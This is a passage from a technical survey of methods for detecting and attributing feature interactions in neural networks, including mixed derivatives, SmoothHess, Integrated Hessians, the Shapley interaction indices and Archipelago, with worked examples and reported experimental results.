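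They used the score to compare ordinary networks with product-unit networks, which multiply powers of their inputs. On data with one true interaction, all five types of network ranked the true pair first every time. But this pair received 60.7% of the total interaction strength in the best product-unit network and 31.0% in an ordinary one. The strength of the true pair was almost the same in both, so the ordinary network had learned more spurious interactions. Its prediction error was also about twice as large.

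In a harder test, the outcome was x1·x2·x3 + x4·x5·x6·x7 plus a little noise, and the data included 20 irrelevant features. For the best product-unit network, the nine highest-ranked pairs were always the nine that actually interact, but only three of the top nine were correct for the other networks. Their larger prediction errors suggest that these networks had not learned the whole function, and a detector cannot find an interaction that the model has not learned.

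### The scale of the output

Features can be additive in a classifier's logit but interact in its probability, as the earlier example with the logit x1 + x2 showed. With one rival class at a logit of 0, this logit is also the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the probability p has the mixed derivative

∂²p/∂x1∂x2 = p·(1 − p)·(1 − 2p)

At log-odds of 2, p is 0.88 and the mixed derivative is about −0.08. At log-odds of −2 it is +0.08, and at 0 it is 0. The same additive model therefore seems to contain a negative interaction for likely outcomes and a positive one for unlikely outcomes.

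Ai and Norton pointed out this problem in 2003 for logit and probit models, the standard regression models for yes/no outcomes. Researchers often add a product term to such models and take its coefficient as the interaction, but even the sign of that coefficient can be wrong on the probability scale. For example, if the log-odds are x1 + x2 + 0.1·x1·x2, the coefficient is 0.1, but the mixed derivative of the probability at (1, 1) is −0.08.

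Logarithms have a similar effect. The product x1·x2 becomes log x1 + log x2, which has no interaction. Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, use this to discover formulas from data. They test for a sum by checking whether the mixed derivative is zero, and for a product by checking whether

f · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j − (∂f/∂x_i)·(∂f/∂x_j) = 0

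which holds when the logarithm of f has no interaction. In the running example, the left side for x2 and x3 is 8·1 − 3·2 = 2, so they interact on both scales. For x1 and x2 it is 8·0 − 2·3 = −6. These two features do not interact in f, but they do in its logarithm.

### Correlated features

If x1 and x2 are equal in every data point, then x1² and x1·x2, the two models used earlier to illustrate spurious interactions, fit the data equally well. So does c·x1·x2 + (1 − c)·x1² for every c. Its mixed derivative is c, so the mixed derivative could have any value, no matter how many data points of this kind are collected.

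A four-point difference needs all four corners of a rectangle, but these data lie on the diagonal and contain at most two. The model's output at the other corners depends on how training happened to extend the model beyond the data, and so does the mixed derivative. If the features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, some data lie near the other corners, but often too few to determine the model's output there.

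One way to make spurious interactions less likely is to prefer models with fewer interactions. When building decision trees, Friedman and Popescu give a bonus to splits that reuse a feature from earlier in the same branch, which makes the tree less likely to combine two correlated features. They use the largest bonus that does not reduce accuracy on new data. The bonus works only for trees, and it favours x1² over x1·x2 even if the product is the true function.

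Tsang and colleagues instead vary the features independently when they query a model. This reveals how the model behaves at the missing corners, but not whether that behaviour is correct. They acknowledge that such unfamiliar inputs may produce false interactions.

### Errors in the second derivative

A model can predict accurately and still have very inaccurate second derivatives. Suppose the true function is x1 + x2 and a network has learned

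x1 + x2 + 0.001·sin(100·x1)·sin(100·x2)

A small ripple in the model's predictions makes them wrong by at most 0.001. Each differentiation multiplies the ripple by 100, so the slopes are wrong by up to 0.1 and the mixed derivative, whose true value is 0, is wrong by up to 10.

Ibata and colleagues found that ordinary neural networks were too inaccurate for their tests and caused both false positives and false negatives. Even a relative error of about 10% in the second derivatives made it unreliable to test whether a mixed derivative was zero. They therefore used a network designed to have accurate derivatives. On a benchmark of physics equations, the typical error in its mixed derivatives was about 1,200 times smaller than in ordinary networks, or 370 times smaller when the ordinary networks were trained further. With the new network, they recovered all 120 equations exactly from noiseless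 data.

Ranking feature pairs can succeed despite moderate errors, but finding an exact formula requires more accuracy. Noisy data also limit how much a better network can help.

Averaging over a region makes the derivatives more reliable. If the data are spread evenly over a rectangle, the signed average of the mixed derivative is the four-point difference divided by the rectangle's area. If no prediction is wrong by more than ε, this average is wrong by at most 4ε divided by the area. For the rippled function on the square from −1 to 1, the limit is 0.001. Dividing the square into 100 equal groups raises the limit to 0.1, still far below the error of 10 possible at a single point. Cui and colleagues similarly prove that, under certain conditions, the error in their group score is at most proportional to the prediction error. But the limit grows as the groups shrink, so accurate predictions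 don't guarantee an accurate mixed derivative at one input.

Retraining the network is a practical way to check detected interactions. Li and colleagues trained each type of network five times on concrete-strength data and compared the ten strongest pairs from each run. Two runs typically shared only six or seven pairs. The pairs had nearly equal scores, so small differences between networks could easily change the ranking. On the simulated data with one true interaction, two runs of an ordinary network shared almost nine of the ten pairs, but nine of the ten were spurious. An interaction that reappears after retraining may therefore still be false.

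## Second derivatives of piecewise-linear networks

Every second derivative of a ReLU network is zero inside its linear regions. A randomly chosen input has zero probability of lying exactly on a border between regions, so the input Hessian is zero almost everywhere. A program that computes it for a trained network returns a matrix of zeros, even if the features interact.

### Curvature at the borders

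The function max(0, x1 + x2) has the gradient (0, 0) where x1 + x2 is negative and (1, 1) where it is positive. Its second derivatives are zero on both sides, but x1 and x2 still interact. The four-point difference for changing both from −1 to 1 is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2, and it would be 0 if the function were additive.

The interaction comes entirely from the line x1 + x2 = 0, where the slope for each feature jumps from 0 to 1. A second derivative measures how much a slope changes per unit of distance. This jump happens over no distance, so the second derivative is undefined on the line. It is zero everywhere else, even though the total curvature across the line is 1.

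Averaging Hessians over noisy inputs, as SmoothGrad does with gradients, still gives zero. As Torop and colleagues point out, each noisy input almost certainly falls inside a linear region, where the Hessian is zero. The average omits the gradient's jumps at the borders between regions, just as SmoothGrad omits a step function's rise. The solution is to smooth the function first and then differentiate it twice.

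### Curvature from the softmax

Probabilities and losses have nonzero Hessians even in a ReLU network, because the softmax is curved. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derived a formula for the Hessian of the loss. With two classes, it is easy to state. If p is the probability of the correct class and g_i is the slope of the difference between the logits for feature i, then inside a region

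∂²loss/∂x_i∂x_j = p·(1 − p)·g_i·g_j

The mixed derivative is large for any two features with steep slopes, whether or not they interact in the logits. For example, if the difference between the logits is x1 + x2, the mixed derivative is about 0.1 where that difference equals 2, even though the logits are additive. We could work out the whole Hessian from the gradient and the probability.

Singla and colleagues proved a similar result for confident networks with many classes. The Hessian then depends on a single direction, parallel to the gradient, so second-order explanations look much like first-order ones. They left open what happens when confidence is low and there are few classes. In both cases, finding interactions in a logit requires smoothing the kinks.

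### Replacing ReLU with softplus

The general form of softplus has a parameter β that controls how closely it follows ReLU:

softplus_β(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz))

The slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1, and a larger β makes the rise more abrupt. At β = 10, the slope goes from 0.1 to 0.9 as z moves from −0.22 to 0.22. At β = 100, the same rise takes a tenth of that distance. The gap between softplus and ReLU is largest at z = 0, where it is log(2)/β, or 0.07 at β = 10.

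Janizek and colleagues replace every ReLU in a trained network with softplus, without retraining, and compute the second derivatives of the resulting network. Their preprint gives the exponent in softplus as −βz, which is a sign error, because the function as printed approximates max(0, −z) rather than ReLU's max(0, z).

Replacing the max in max(0, x1 + x2) with softplus gives a mixed derivative of β/4 on the line x1 + x2 = 0, which is 2.5 at β = 10.

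A smaller β reduces the computation needed. Janizek and colleagues average second derivatives at points along a path from a baseline to the input. For a single softplus unit with d inputs, they proved that the number of points needed to keep the error below ε is at most of the order dβ²/ε. Halving β cuts this limit to a quarter, and they saw the same pattern in deeper networks. But a smaller β also makes the softplus network differ more from the one the user wanted to explain.

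Another weakness of softplus is that the result depends on how the network is written. The functions max(0, z) and max(0, 2z)/2 are identical, but at β = 10 their softplus versions have second derivatives of 2.5 and 5 at z = 0. So two ReLU networks that have the same output for every input can get different interaction scores, which violates implementation invariance.

In a deep network, softplus also smooths each unit separately. For a single unit without a bias term, it acts much like Gaussian smoothing of the gradient, but Torop and colleagues note that this theory does not extend to networks with several units and layers. The user can't easily tell which surrounding inputs influence the score, or by how much.

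Lerman and colleagues avoided the replacement in their regression experiments by training networks with GELU, another smooth alternative to ReLU. This works for new models but not for a ReLU network already in use.

### SmoothHess: noise times gradient

Torop and colleagues smooth the network's output instead of its units. Let h(x) = E[f(x + δ)] be the blurred model from the discussion of SmoothGrad, where δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every feature. Their method, SmoothHess, uses the Hessian of h, which exists everywhere even though f has kinks.

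Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian noise, makes it possible to estimate this Hessian from gradients alone. For a differentiable function g that doesn't grow too fast, the lemma is

E[δ_i · g(x + δ)] / σ² = E[∂g/∂x_i (x + δ)]

The right side is an average slope of g, and the left side can be computed from the values of g alone. If g is the slope of a smooth model with respect to feature j, the right side is the model's average mixed derivative.

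In a ReLU network this slope jumps, so the lemma does not apply. The right side is zero and the left side usually is not. Torop and colleagues proved that the left side is still useful, because it equals the mixed derivative of the blurred model. A short derivation shows why:

1. The slope of h for feature j is the average slope of f, or ∫ ∂f/∂x_j (z) · q(z − x) dz, where q is the density of the noise.
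2. In this integral, x appears only in q, which is smooth. Differentiating q(z − x) with respect to x_i multiplies it by (z_i − x_i)/σ².
3. Since z − x is the noise δ, the result is

∂²h/∂x_i∂x_j = E[δ_i · ∂f/∂x_j (x + δ)] / σ²

This formula measures whether the slope for feature j tends to be higher when the noise raises feature i. In the running example, the slope for x2 at a noisy input is 3 + δ3. Multiplying it by δ3 and averaging gives σ², and dividing by σ² gives 1, the correct mixed derivative. For max(0, x1 + x2) at (0, 0), the slope for x2 is 1 when δ1 + δ2 is positive and 0 otherwise, so it tends to be higher when δ1 is positive, and the formula gives about 0.28/σ.

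The algorithm has five steps:

1. Choose an output, an input x and a noise width σ.
2. Draw n noise vectors δ.
3. Compute the gradient at each noisy input x + δ.
4. Multiply every entry of δ by every entry of the matching gradient to get a d-by-d matrix. Average these n matrices and divide by σ².
5. Average the result with its transpose, because a finite sample doesn't give a perfectly symmetric matrix.

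The same gradients also give a SmoothGrad map at almost no extra cost.

### How many samples it takes

The estimate can be very noisy. In the running example with σ = 0.1, the true interaction between x2 and x3 is 1, but after 100 gradients the estimate has a standard error of 1.8. Most of this error comes from multiplying the constant part of each slope by random noise. Torop and colleagues found that using each noise vector twice, once as δ and once as −δ, can speed up convergence. The constant parts then cancel, and the standard error for 100 gradients falls to 0.14. Without this pairing, halving σ would double the error.

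They also proved how many samples are enough. With probability at least 1 − γ, no entry of the estimated matrix is wrong by more than ε if

n ≥ (4/ε²) · (C·√d + √(log(4/γ)/c))²

(The theorem takes the larger of two such expressions with different constants, and it bounds the error of the whole matrix, which is a stronger guarantee.) The required number of samples n grows roughly in proportion to the number of features and to 1/ε². The constants C and c depend on the network and the noise, so a user can't choose n from the theorem alone.

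The full matrix also takes a lot of memory to store and a lot of computation to update. For ImageNet photographs, it has more than 10 billion entries. Torop and colleagues suggest estimating only its leading eigenvectors, the directions in which the curvature is strongest. To study a single feature, one can compute just that feature's row by multiplying each gradient by the feature's noise, which needs only d numbers per sample.

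### Tests on toy data and images

In the first test, Torop and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network on a function of two features that equals K·x1·x2, with K = 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants. A method that weights all directions equally should give the average, 2.5, as the interaction at the origin. SmoothHess gave about 2.5 for every σ from roughly 0.06 to 1. The softplus score matched 2.5 only at values of β between 100 and about 3,000, although they tried values from 0.1 to 10,000.

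This confirms that SmoothHess treats directions symmetrically, as designed. But 2.5 may not be a good explanation, since it doesn't describe any of the quadrants and has the wrong sign for one.

The image experiments tested how well the derivatives describe a network near a given input. From the output at the input, a gradient and a Hessian, they built a quadratic approximation of the network, then measured its mean squared error at random points within a radius r. The table gives the errors for the predicted class's logit at r = 0.25, in millionths:

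| Approximation | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4,200 | 3,800 | 300,000 |
| Softplus gradient | 4.6 | 3.2 | 13,000 |
| SmoothGrad | 4.5 | 3.0 | 13,000 |
| Softplus gradient and Hessian | 1.2 | 0.96 | 2,100 |
| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 0.96 | 0.65 | 980 |

SmoothHess had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of data set, output and radius, even though it was tuned over only three noise widths, compared with over 100 values of β for softplus. Most of the improvement over SmoothGrad came from including a Hessian at all. The softplus Hessian did nearly as well as SmoothHess on MNIST, but its error was about twice as large on CIFAR-10. The standard deviation of the CIFAR-10 errors across images was almost five times the mean. A low error is evidence that the matrix as a whole is accurate, but it doesn't show that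 the score for any particular pair of pixels is right.

They then used the approximations to attack the classifiers, looking for a small change to the image that would most reduce the probability of the predicted class. With changes of length 0.4 on CIFAR-10, the prediction stayed the same for 15.0% of images with SmoothHess and SmoothGrad, 17.0% with SmoothGrad alone, 23.5% with the softplus gradient and Hessian, and 34.0% with the plain gradient. The interactions added little to these attacks, since the first two results differ by only 4 of 200 images and SmoothGrad alone was better for changes of length 1.0.

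Adding the unsmoothed Hessian of the probability to the plain gradient reduced the 34.0% only to 32.5%. This fits Singla and colleagues' finding that the softmax's curvature often adds little to the gradient.

### Interactions in a breathing test

Torop and colleagues also applied SmoothHess to a convolutional network that predicts how much air a patient can breathe out in one second. The network's input is a recording of 300 measurements from a spirometry test, in which the patient blows into a device that records the volume of air over time. The researchers took 8,721 recordings from the UK Biobank that the device had flagged for coughing, trained the network on 80% of them and kept the rest for testing.

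They grouped the measurements into half-second intervals and examined two recordings. In one, the patient coughed during the first four seconds, which appears as a plateau in the curve. The first half-second had a fairly low SmoothGrad score but interacted strongly with the plateaus. In the other recording, which had no detectable cough in that period, the first half-second had a high SmoothGrad score and weaker interactions.

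A cough could plausibly change how informative the start of the breath is, but two recordings can't establish that the network works this way in general. A comparison of two network designs gives some further support. Interactions were mainly between nearby times in a network with narrow convolution filters and spanned longer intervals in one with wide filters, as we would expect from their structures.

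### The alternative in H-Sets

Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, use Hessians to find groups of interacting pixels. They rejected softplus because it produced noisy interaction patterns, and adopted a different replacement from Zhang and colleagues. Their formula is written as a derivative, so it takes the place of ReLU's slope:

- z/√(z² + τ) + 1 for z < 0
- z/√(z² + τ) for z ≥ 0

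The plots use τ = 0.001. Far from zero, the formula's slope is close to ReLU's, which is 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z. Near zero, the slope rises to 1 as z approaches 0 from below, drops to 0 at z = 0, and then rises to 1 again. A program that differentiates the two parts separately includes both rises but not the drop, so the total curvature across a kink is 2 instead of 1. Replacing ReLU with ½(z + √(z² + τ)) would avoid this, because its slope rises steadily from 0 to 1.

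The plots compare the slopes and second derivatives of ReLU, softplus and the new function, but they don't show whether the resulting interactions are more accurate. Part of the difference could come from the amount of smoothing. At τ = 0.001, the new function's second derivative at z = 0 is about 32, which softplus reaches only at β = 126. A fairer comparison would match the widths of the two functions.

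### Choosing and reporting the width

Every one of these methods requires the user to choose a width, and the score depends heavily on it. The table shows the mixed derivative of max(0, x1 + x2) on the kink and at a short distance from it:

| Smoothing | At x1 + x2 = 0 | At x1 + x2 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 2.5 | 0.07 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 25 | 0.00 |
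| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.01 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.01 | 28 | 0.00 |

As the smoothing narrows, the score grows without limit at the kink and falls to zero elsewhere, so it doesn't settle on a correct value. But the total curvature, which is the integral of the second derivative across the kink, is 1 in every row, the full change in slope. A score of 2.8 means little unless we know the smoothing width, and a fixed threshold for deciding that two features interact, such as the 0.5 that Mehrotra and colleagues use, means something different at each width.

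The smoothing width σ can change the sign of the estimated mixed derivative. Torop and colleagues trained a network on data in which this derivative was 1 within a distance of 1.2 from the origin and −5 further out. At the origin, SmoothHess gave an estimate of about 1 for σ between 0.01 and 0.3, and the estimate fell towards −5 as σ approached 1. Both estimates are reasonable because they describe neighbourhoods of different sizes. No value of β made softplus follow this pattern.

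A sensible way to choose the width σ is to first decide the size r of the input changes that matter. Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a length close to σ√d, so setting σ = r/√d puts most noisy inputs at about distance r from the original. Torop and colleagues tried this value, three-quarters of it and half of it in the approximation test, and three-quarters worked best every time. With that factor, r = 0.25 gives σ = 0.0034 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values.

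Softplus has no comparable rule. For the same radius of 0.25, the best β for the logit was 400 on MNIST and 11.5 on CIFAR-10, so a value that suits one network may be far off for another. The best β also fell by about half on MNIST each time the radius doubled. (Their text describes the two as proportional, but their figures show the opposite relationship.)

The best width also depends on the purpose. Torop and colleagues abandoned the rule for the attacks, because an attack depends on the network's extreme behaviour near the input rather than its average behaviour. For attacks that changed a CIFAR-10 input by a distance of 0.4, the best σ was 0.02, which puts most noisy inputs about 1.1 from the original.

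Anyone reporting an interaction score should therefore state the smoothing method, its width and the scale of the features, and repeat the calculation at several widths. If a pair's score keeps its sign and rank, the result is less likely to depend on an arbitrary choice. If not, the scores at different widths show the distance at which the interaction changes.

The four-point difference avoids smoothing, but the user still has to choose how far to move each feature. For max(0, x1 + x2), moving both features from −1 to 1 gives a difference of 2, while moving them from −0.1 to 0.1 gives 0.2. Moving them from 1 to 2 gives 0, because the function has no kink in that range.

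## Dividing a prediction among interacting features

A test for interactions can detect that x2 and x3 interact in the running example, but it doesn't measure how much of the output of 8 comes from their interaction. Integrated Gradients divides the whole 8 among single features, so it gives no separate score for a joint effect. Several methods also assign scores to pairs or larger groups of features, but they give different scores even for a simple product because they follow different rules for dividing a joint effect.

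### Integrated Hessians

In Integrated Hessians, Janizek and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to its own output. If φ_i(x) is the Integrated Gradients score of feature i, the new score Γ_ij measures how much feature j contributed to it. The formula takes three steps:

1. At any point y, the score of feature i is (y_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α·(y − x')) dα.
2. Differentiate this with respect to y_j. Inside the integral y_j appears multiplied by α, so the chain rule gives (y_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ α · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j dα.
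3. Move y along the line from the baseline to the input. At the fraction β, y_i − x'_i equals β·(x_i − x'_i). Integrate over β and multiply by x_j − x'_j.

For two different features, the result is

Γ_ij(x) = (x_i − x'_i)·(x_j − x'_j) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (x' + αβ·(x − x')) dα dβ

When j is the same feature as i, y_i also appears in front of the integral in step 1, so the product rule adds a first-order term. The self-term, with all derivatives again at x' + αβ·(x − x'), is

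Γ_ii(x) = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i dα dβ + (x_i − x'_i)² · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂x_i² dα dβ

Because φ_i is zero at the baseline and Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, the scores Γ_i1, …, Γ_id add up to φ_i(x). Adding these totals over all features gives f(x) − f(x'), which Janizek and colleagues call interaction completeness. The self-term Γ_ii equals φ_i minus the cross-terms, and they interpret it as the feature's main effect. If a feature interacts with no other, its self-term equals its Integrated Gradients score. For a smooth model, Γ_ij equals Γ_ji, so the total for a pair of features is 2Γ_ij.

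The derivatives depend on α and β only through their product s, so the double integral in Γ_ij equals a single integral over s with weight s·ln(1/s). This weight is zero at the baseline and at the input, and peaks about 37% of the way from the baseline to the input, so curvature close to the input contributes little.

In practice, a program averages second derivatives over a grid of points. A ReLU network first needs its ReLUs replaced with a smooth function such as softplus. Janizek and colleagues found that about 50 points were often enough for the scores to add up approximately, and that fewer than 300 were always enough. In a simulated test with known interactions, a variant called Expected Hessians, which averages over baselines from the training data, identified the interactions better than using either of two single baselines.

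### XOR and saturated inputs

The logical function XOR is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A formula that agrees with it is

f(x) = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2

At the input (1, 1), the output is 0. At a fraction α of the way along the line from the baseline (0, 0) to this input, each feature has the slope 1 − 2α, which averages to zero over the line. Integrated Gradients therefore gives (0, 0), the same scores it gives the baseline itself. A user can't tell from these scores whether the two features cancel or are both absent.

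Integrated Hessians distinguishes (1, 1) from (0, 0). At (1, 1), the mixed derivative is −2 and αβ averages 1/4, so each cross-term is −0.5. The slope 1 − 2αβ averages 0.5, so each self-term is 0.5. The four terms add up to 0, as completeness requires, but the self-terms show a positive effect of each feature and the cross-terms show a negative interaction. At (0, 0), all four terms are zero.

The Hessian at the input also reveals the interaction in this formula, since the mixed derivative is −2 everywhere, but it can miss an interaction in a trained network. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on XOR and found that its output was flat around all four possible inputs, so every second derivative was zero there. Integrated Hessians still detected the interaction, with self-terms of 5.48 and cross-terms of −5.48, because the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses the curved region between those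 points.

For the function 1 − exp(−5·(x1 + x2)), the mixed derivative at (1, 1) is only −0.001 because the output has levelled off. The cross-terms are much larger in magnitude, at −0.47 each, and the self-terms are 0.97 each. The two cross-terms sum to −0.94, close to the four-point difference of −0.99 from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

### A product that acquires main effects

In the running example, Integrated Hessians gives the following scores:

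| | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total (Integrated Gradients score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| x2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| x3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The nine entries add up to 8. The method splits the 6 contributed by the product x2·x3 into four terms of 1.5 and puts two of them on the diagonal, where it records main effects. Raising x2 alone from 0 to 2 does not change the prediction, so it is hard to see why x2 should have a main effect of 1.5.

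The score makes more sense as an explanation of x2's Integrated Gradients score, which is 3 because both x2 and x3 are above zero. The method credits each feature with half of that 3. This explains x2's score consistently, but it will mislead a user who reads the diagonal as the effect of each feature alone.

### The Shapley interaction index

The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens proposed in 1999, gives the whole 6 to the pair. Like the Shapley value, it treats features as players in a game. The value v(S) of any set S of features is the model's output when the features in S have their input values and the rest have their baseline values.

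A game is defined only for whole sets, but it has a smooth version that we can differentiate. As Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, explain, the multilinear extension gives each feature a probability z_i of being in the set and takes the expected value of v:

ṽ(z) = Σ_S v(S) · Π_{i in S} z_i · Π_{i not in S} (1 − z_i)

The Shapley value of feature i is the average slope of ṽ along the diagonal, where every probability has the same value t:

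Shapley_i = ∫₀¹ ∂ṽ/∂z_i (t, …, t) dt

The interaction index replaces the slope with the mixed derivative:

I_ij = ∫₀¹ ∂²ṽ/∂z_i∂z_j (t, …, t) dt

Since ṽ is linear in each z_i, its mixed derivative is an average of four-point differences. Each difference switches features i and j between their baseline and input values, while every other feature has its input value with probability t. The index is thus the average four-point difference over settings of the other features.

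The running example has the extension ṽ(z) = 2·z1 + 6·z2·z3. Its mixed derivative with respect to z2 and z3 is 6 everywhere, so the index is 6. If we rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1, Integrated Hessians uses the same second derivative and differs only in the weights. The factor αβ averages 1/4, so each of the two cross-terms is 1.5, and they add up to 3, half of the index.

The two methods also differ in what they can detect in curved functions. At (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, x1·x2 and x1²·x2 define the same game, so the index is 1 for both. Integrated Hessians depends on how the functions behave between the baseline and the input, so its totals for the pair differ, at 1/2 and 4/9 respectively.

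The index does not satisfy completeness. In the running example, the Shapley values (2, 3, 3) already add up to the full 8, so including the pair's score of 6 would bring the total to 14. A later version, the Shapley–Taylor index, restores completeness by giving each single feature only the effect of changing it alone. Its scores are (2, 0, 0) for the features and 6 for the pair, which add up to 8.

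Both indices are slow to calculate exactly, because the number of sets doubles with every feature. Heidari and Rabusseau reduce the number of model runs for graphs such as molecules by fitting a compact approximation of ṽ to a sample of sets. Each slope along the diagonal is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1 for n features, so n evaluations of the approximation determine it exactly. Their Shapley values had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact ones after as few as 50 model runs. The approach relies on the model's interactions being mostly local, as they often are in graph networks.

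### Distributing synergies

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) explains such disagreements by splitting a model into pure interactions, called synergies. The synergy of a group of features depends on exactly those features and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline value. For a given baseline, every function splits into synergies in exactly one way. The synergy of a single feature is the change in output when only that feature moves from its baseline value to its input value. The synergy of a pair is its four-point difference with all other features at the baseline.

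The running example has two synergies, 2·x1 for x1 alone and x2·x3 for the pair. Methods that satisfy linearity differ only in how they distribute each synergy. The Shapley value divides it equally among the features in the group. Integrated Gradients divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. For x1¹⁰⁰·x2, it gives 100/101 of the value to x1, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the Integrated Gradients split more equitable because it reflects how the function works.

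Integrated Hessians also follows the exponents. If feature i has the exponent m_i and all the exponents add up to M, then

- the pair of features i and j receives 2·m_i·m_j / M² of the value
- feature i receives m_i² / M² as a main effect

For x2·x3, the pair gets 1/2 and each feature gets 1/4, as in the table above. For x1¹⁰⁰·x2, x1 gets 98% as a main effect and the pair gets only 2%, even though x1 has no effect when x2 is zero. An analyst using these scores to find interactions could easily miss this one.

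Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose a rule that excludes this result. A method that scores groups of up to k features should assign any synergy of k or fewer features entirely to the group made up of exactly those features. Integrated Hessians breaks this rule, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer two alternatives. Augmented Integrated Hessians assigns the synergies of single features and pairs directly, then applies the original method to the rest. Sum of Powers also assigns larger synergies only to pairs, giving more to pairs with high exponents.

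The table compares how the methods distribute two products that both equal 6 at (1, 2, 3):

| Method | x2·x3: pair | x2·x3: each feature | x1·x2·x3: each pair | x1·x2·x3: each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 3 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Augmented Integrated Hessians | 6 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum of Powers | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | 6 | none | 3 | none |

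A method limited to pairs has to assign a three-way synergy to pairs, single features, or both, and no choice is obviously right. It can assign a two-way product entirely to its pair, so the criticism of Integrated Hessians is convincing in that case. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists and recommend choosing one to suit the purpose. Someone searching for strong pairs, for example, might prefer a method that assigns synergies among three or more features only to pairs.

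Their argument depends on a baseline that represents the absence of every feature. With the baseline (0, 1, 1), the synergy of x2 and x3 in the running example is 2 instead of 6. Their results for gradient methods also assume that the function equals its Taylor series, which excludes ReLU networks unless the user smooths them.

### Speed and accuracy

Janizek and colleagues timed the calculation of all pairwise scores for 1,000 inputs, using a five-layer network with 5, 50 or 500 features. Integrated Hessians was slower than existing methods when there were few features but scaled better than most of them. Even with only 200 samples, an approximation of the Shapley interaction index could not finish the 500-feature case, which would have taken about 1,000 hours. The number of model runs that exact Shapley methods need grows exponentially with the number of features. Integrated Hessians needs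 only polynomial time, and a graphics processor can calculate many second derivatives in parallel. It is still impractical for images. With 50 points on the path, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would need about 7.5 million Hessian-vector products.

They measured accuracy with a version of remove-and-retrain, a test that removes what a method ranks as most important, retrains the model and records how much the error rises. Deleting two features would also delete their main effects, so they removed interactions from the labels instead. Each label was a weighted sum of 20 interactions among 10 features. To remove an interaction, they multiplied its term by random noise and retrained the network. A method that ranks the largest interactions first should make the error rise fastest. They repeated the test with five kinds of interaction: products, maxima, minima, and the hyperbolic tangent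 and cosine of a sum.

The paper's preprint is inconsistent about the result. In the text, Janizek and colleagues claim that Integrated Hessians did better than all existing methods on every kind of interaction, but their figure caption makes an exception for the sampled Shapley interaction index. The version published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2021 resolves this by reporting that Integrated Hessians performed equivalently to both the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley–Taylor index and better than the other methods, so its advantage over the Shapley methods is speed.

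We would expect this tie for products. If the model has learned the products correctly, Integrated Hessians gives every pair half its Shapley interaction index, so the two rankings are identical. The test checks only the ranking, so it cannot show whether a method is right to count half of a product as main effects.

Janizek and colleagues also compared the scores with those from a network with random weights and from one trained on shuffled labels. The rank correlation was zero in both cases, so the scores depend on what the network has learned.

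One application of Integrated Hessians used a network trained on 12,362 measurements of how leukaemia patients' cancer cells responded to pairs of drugs. Integrated Gradients ranked venetoclax as the most important drug, but its score varied from sample to sample. Integrated Hessians showed that part of this variation came from the second drug in the pair, and that venetoclax had a strong negative interaction with artemisinin. External data confirmed that these two drugs have less effect together than their separate effects would suggest. The interaction tended to be more negative in patients with higher activity in a group of cancer-related genes, which suggests a hypothesis for biologists to test.

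### Archipelago: interaction and contribution

In *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (2020), Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu objected that methods such as Integrated Hessians and Shapley–Taylor confuse how far a group of features departs from additivity with how much the group contributes to the prediction. These two quantities can have opposite signs. In a negative film review, the words "bad" and "awful" can have a positive interaction score because the second word adds less negativity than it would alone, even though the two words together make the prediction more negative.

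The saturated function 1 − exp(−5·(x1 + x2)) has the same property with the signs reversed. At (1, 1) the features together raise the output by 1.00, but their four-point difference is −0.99. A user who took this difference as the pair's contribution would wrongly conclude that the features lower the output.

Tsang and colleagues propose a framework called Archipelago, which uses separate formulas for the two quantities. ArchAttribute measures the contribution of a group I by giving only those features their input values:

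contribution(I) = f(input values for I, baseline values for the rest) − f(x')

In the running example, this gives 2 for x1 and 6 for the pair of x2 and x3. If the groups do not interact, their contributions add up to f(x) − f(x'). The method satisfies a new axiom, set attribution, which requires that when a model is a sum of functions of separate groups, each group receives the value of its own function. Integrated Hessians fails this axiom, but Integrated Gradients satisfies it if the user adds the scores within each group, which gives 3 + 3 = 6 for x2 and x3.

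ArchDetect finds the groups by calculating the four-point difference for every pair of features twice, once with all other features at their input values and once with them at the baseline, and averaging the squares. It then merges overlapping pairs into one group. Using only these two settings avoids testing every combination of the other features, but it can miss interactions among more than three features that require a mixture of input and baseline values. Tsang and colleagues consider such interactions unlikely, since a baseline value is supposed to carry no information.

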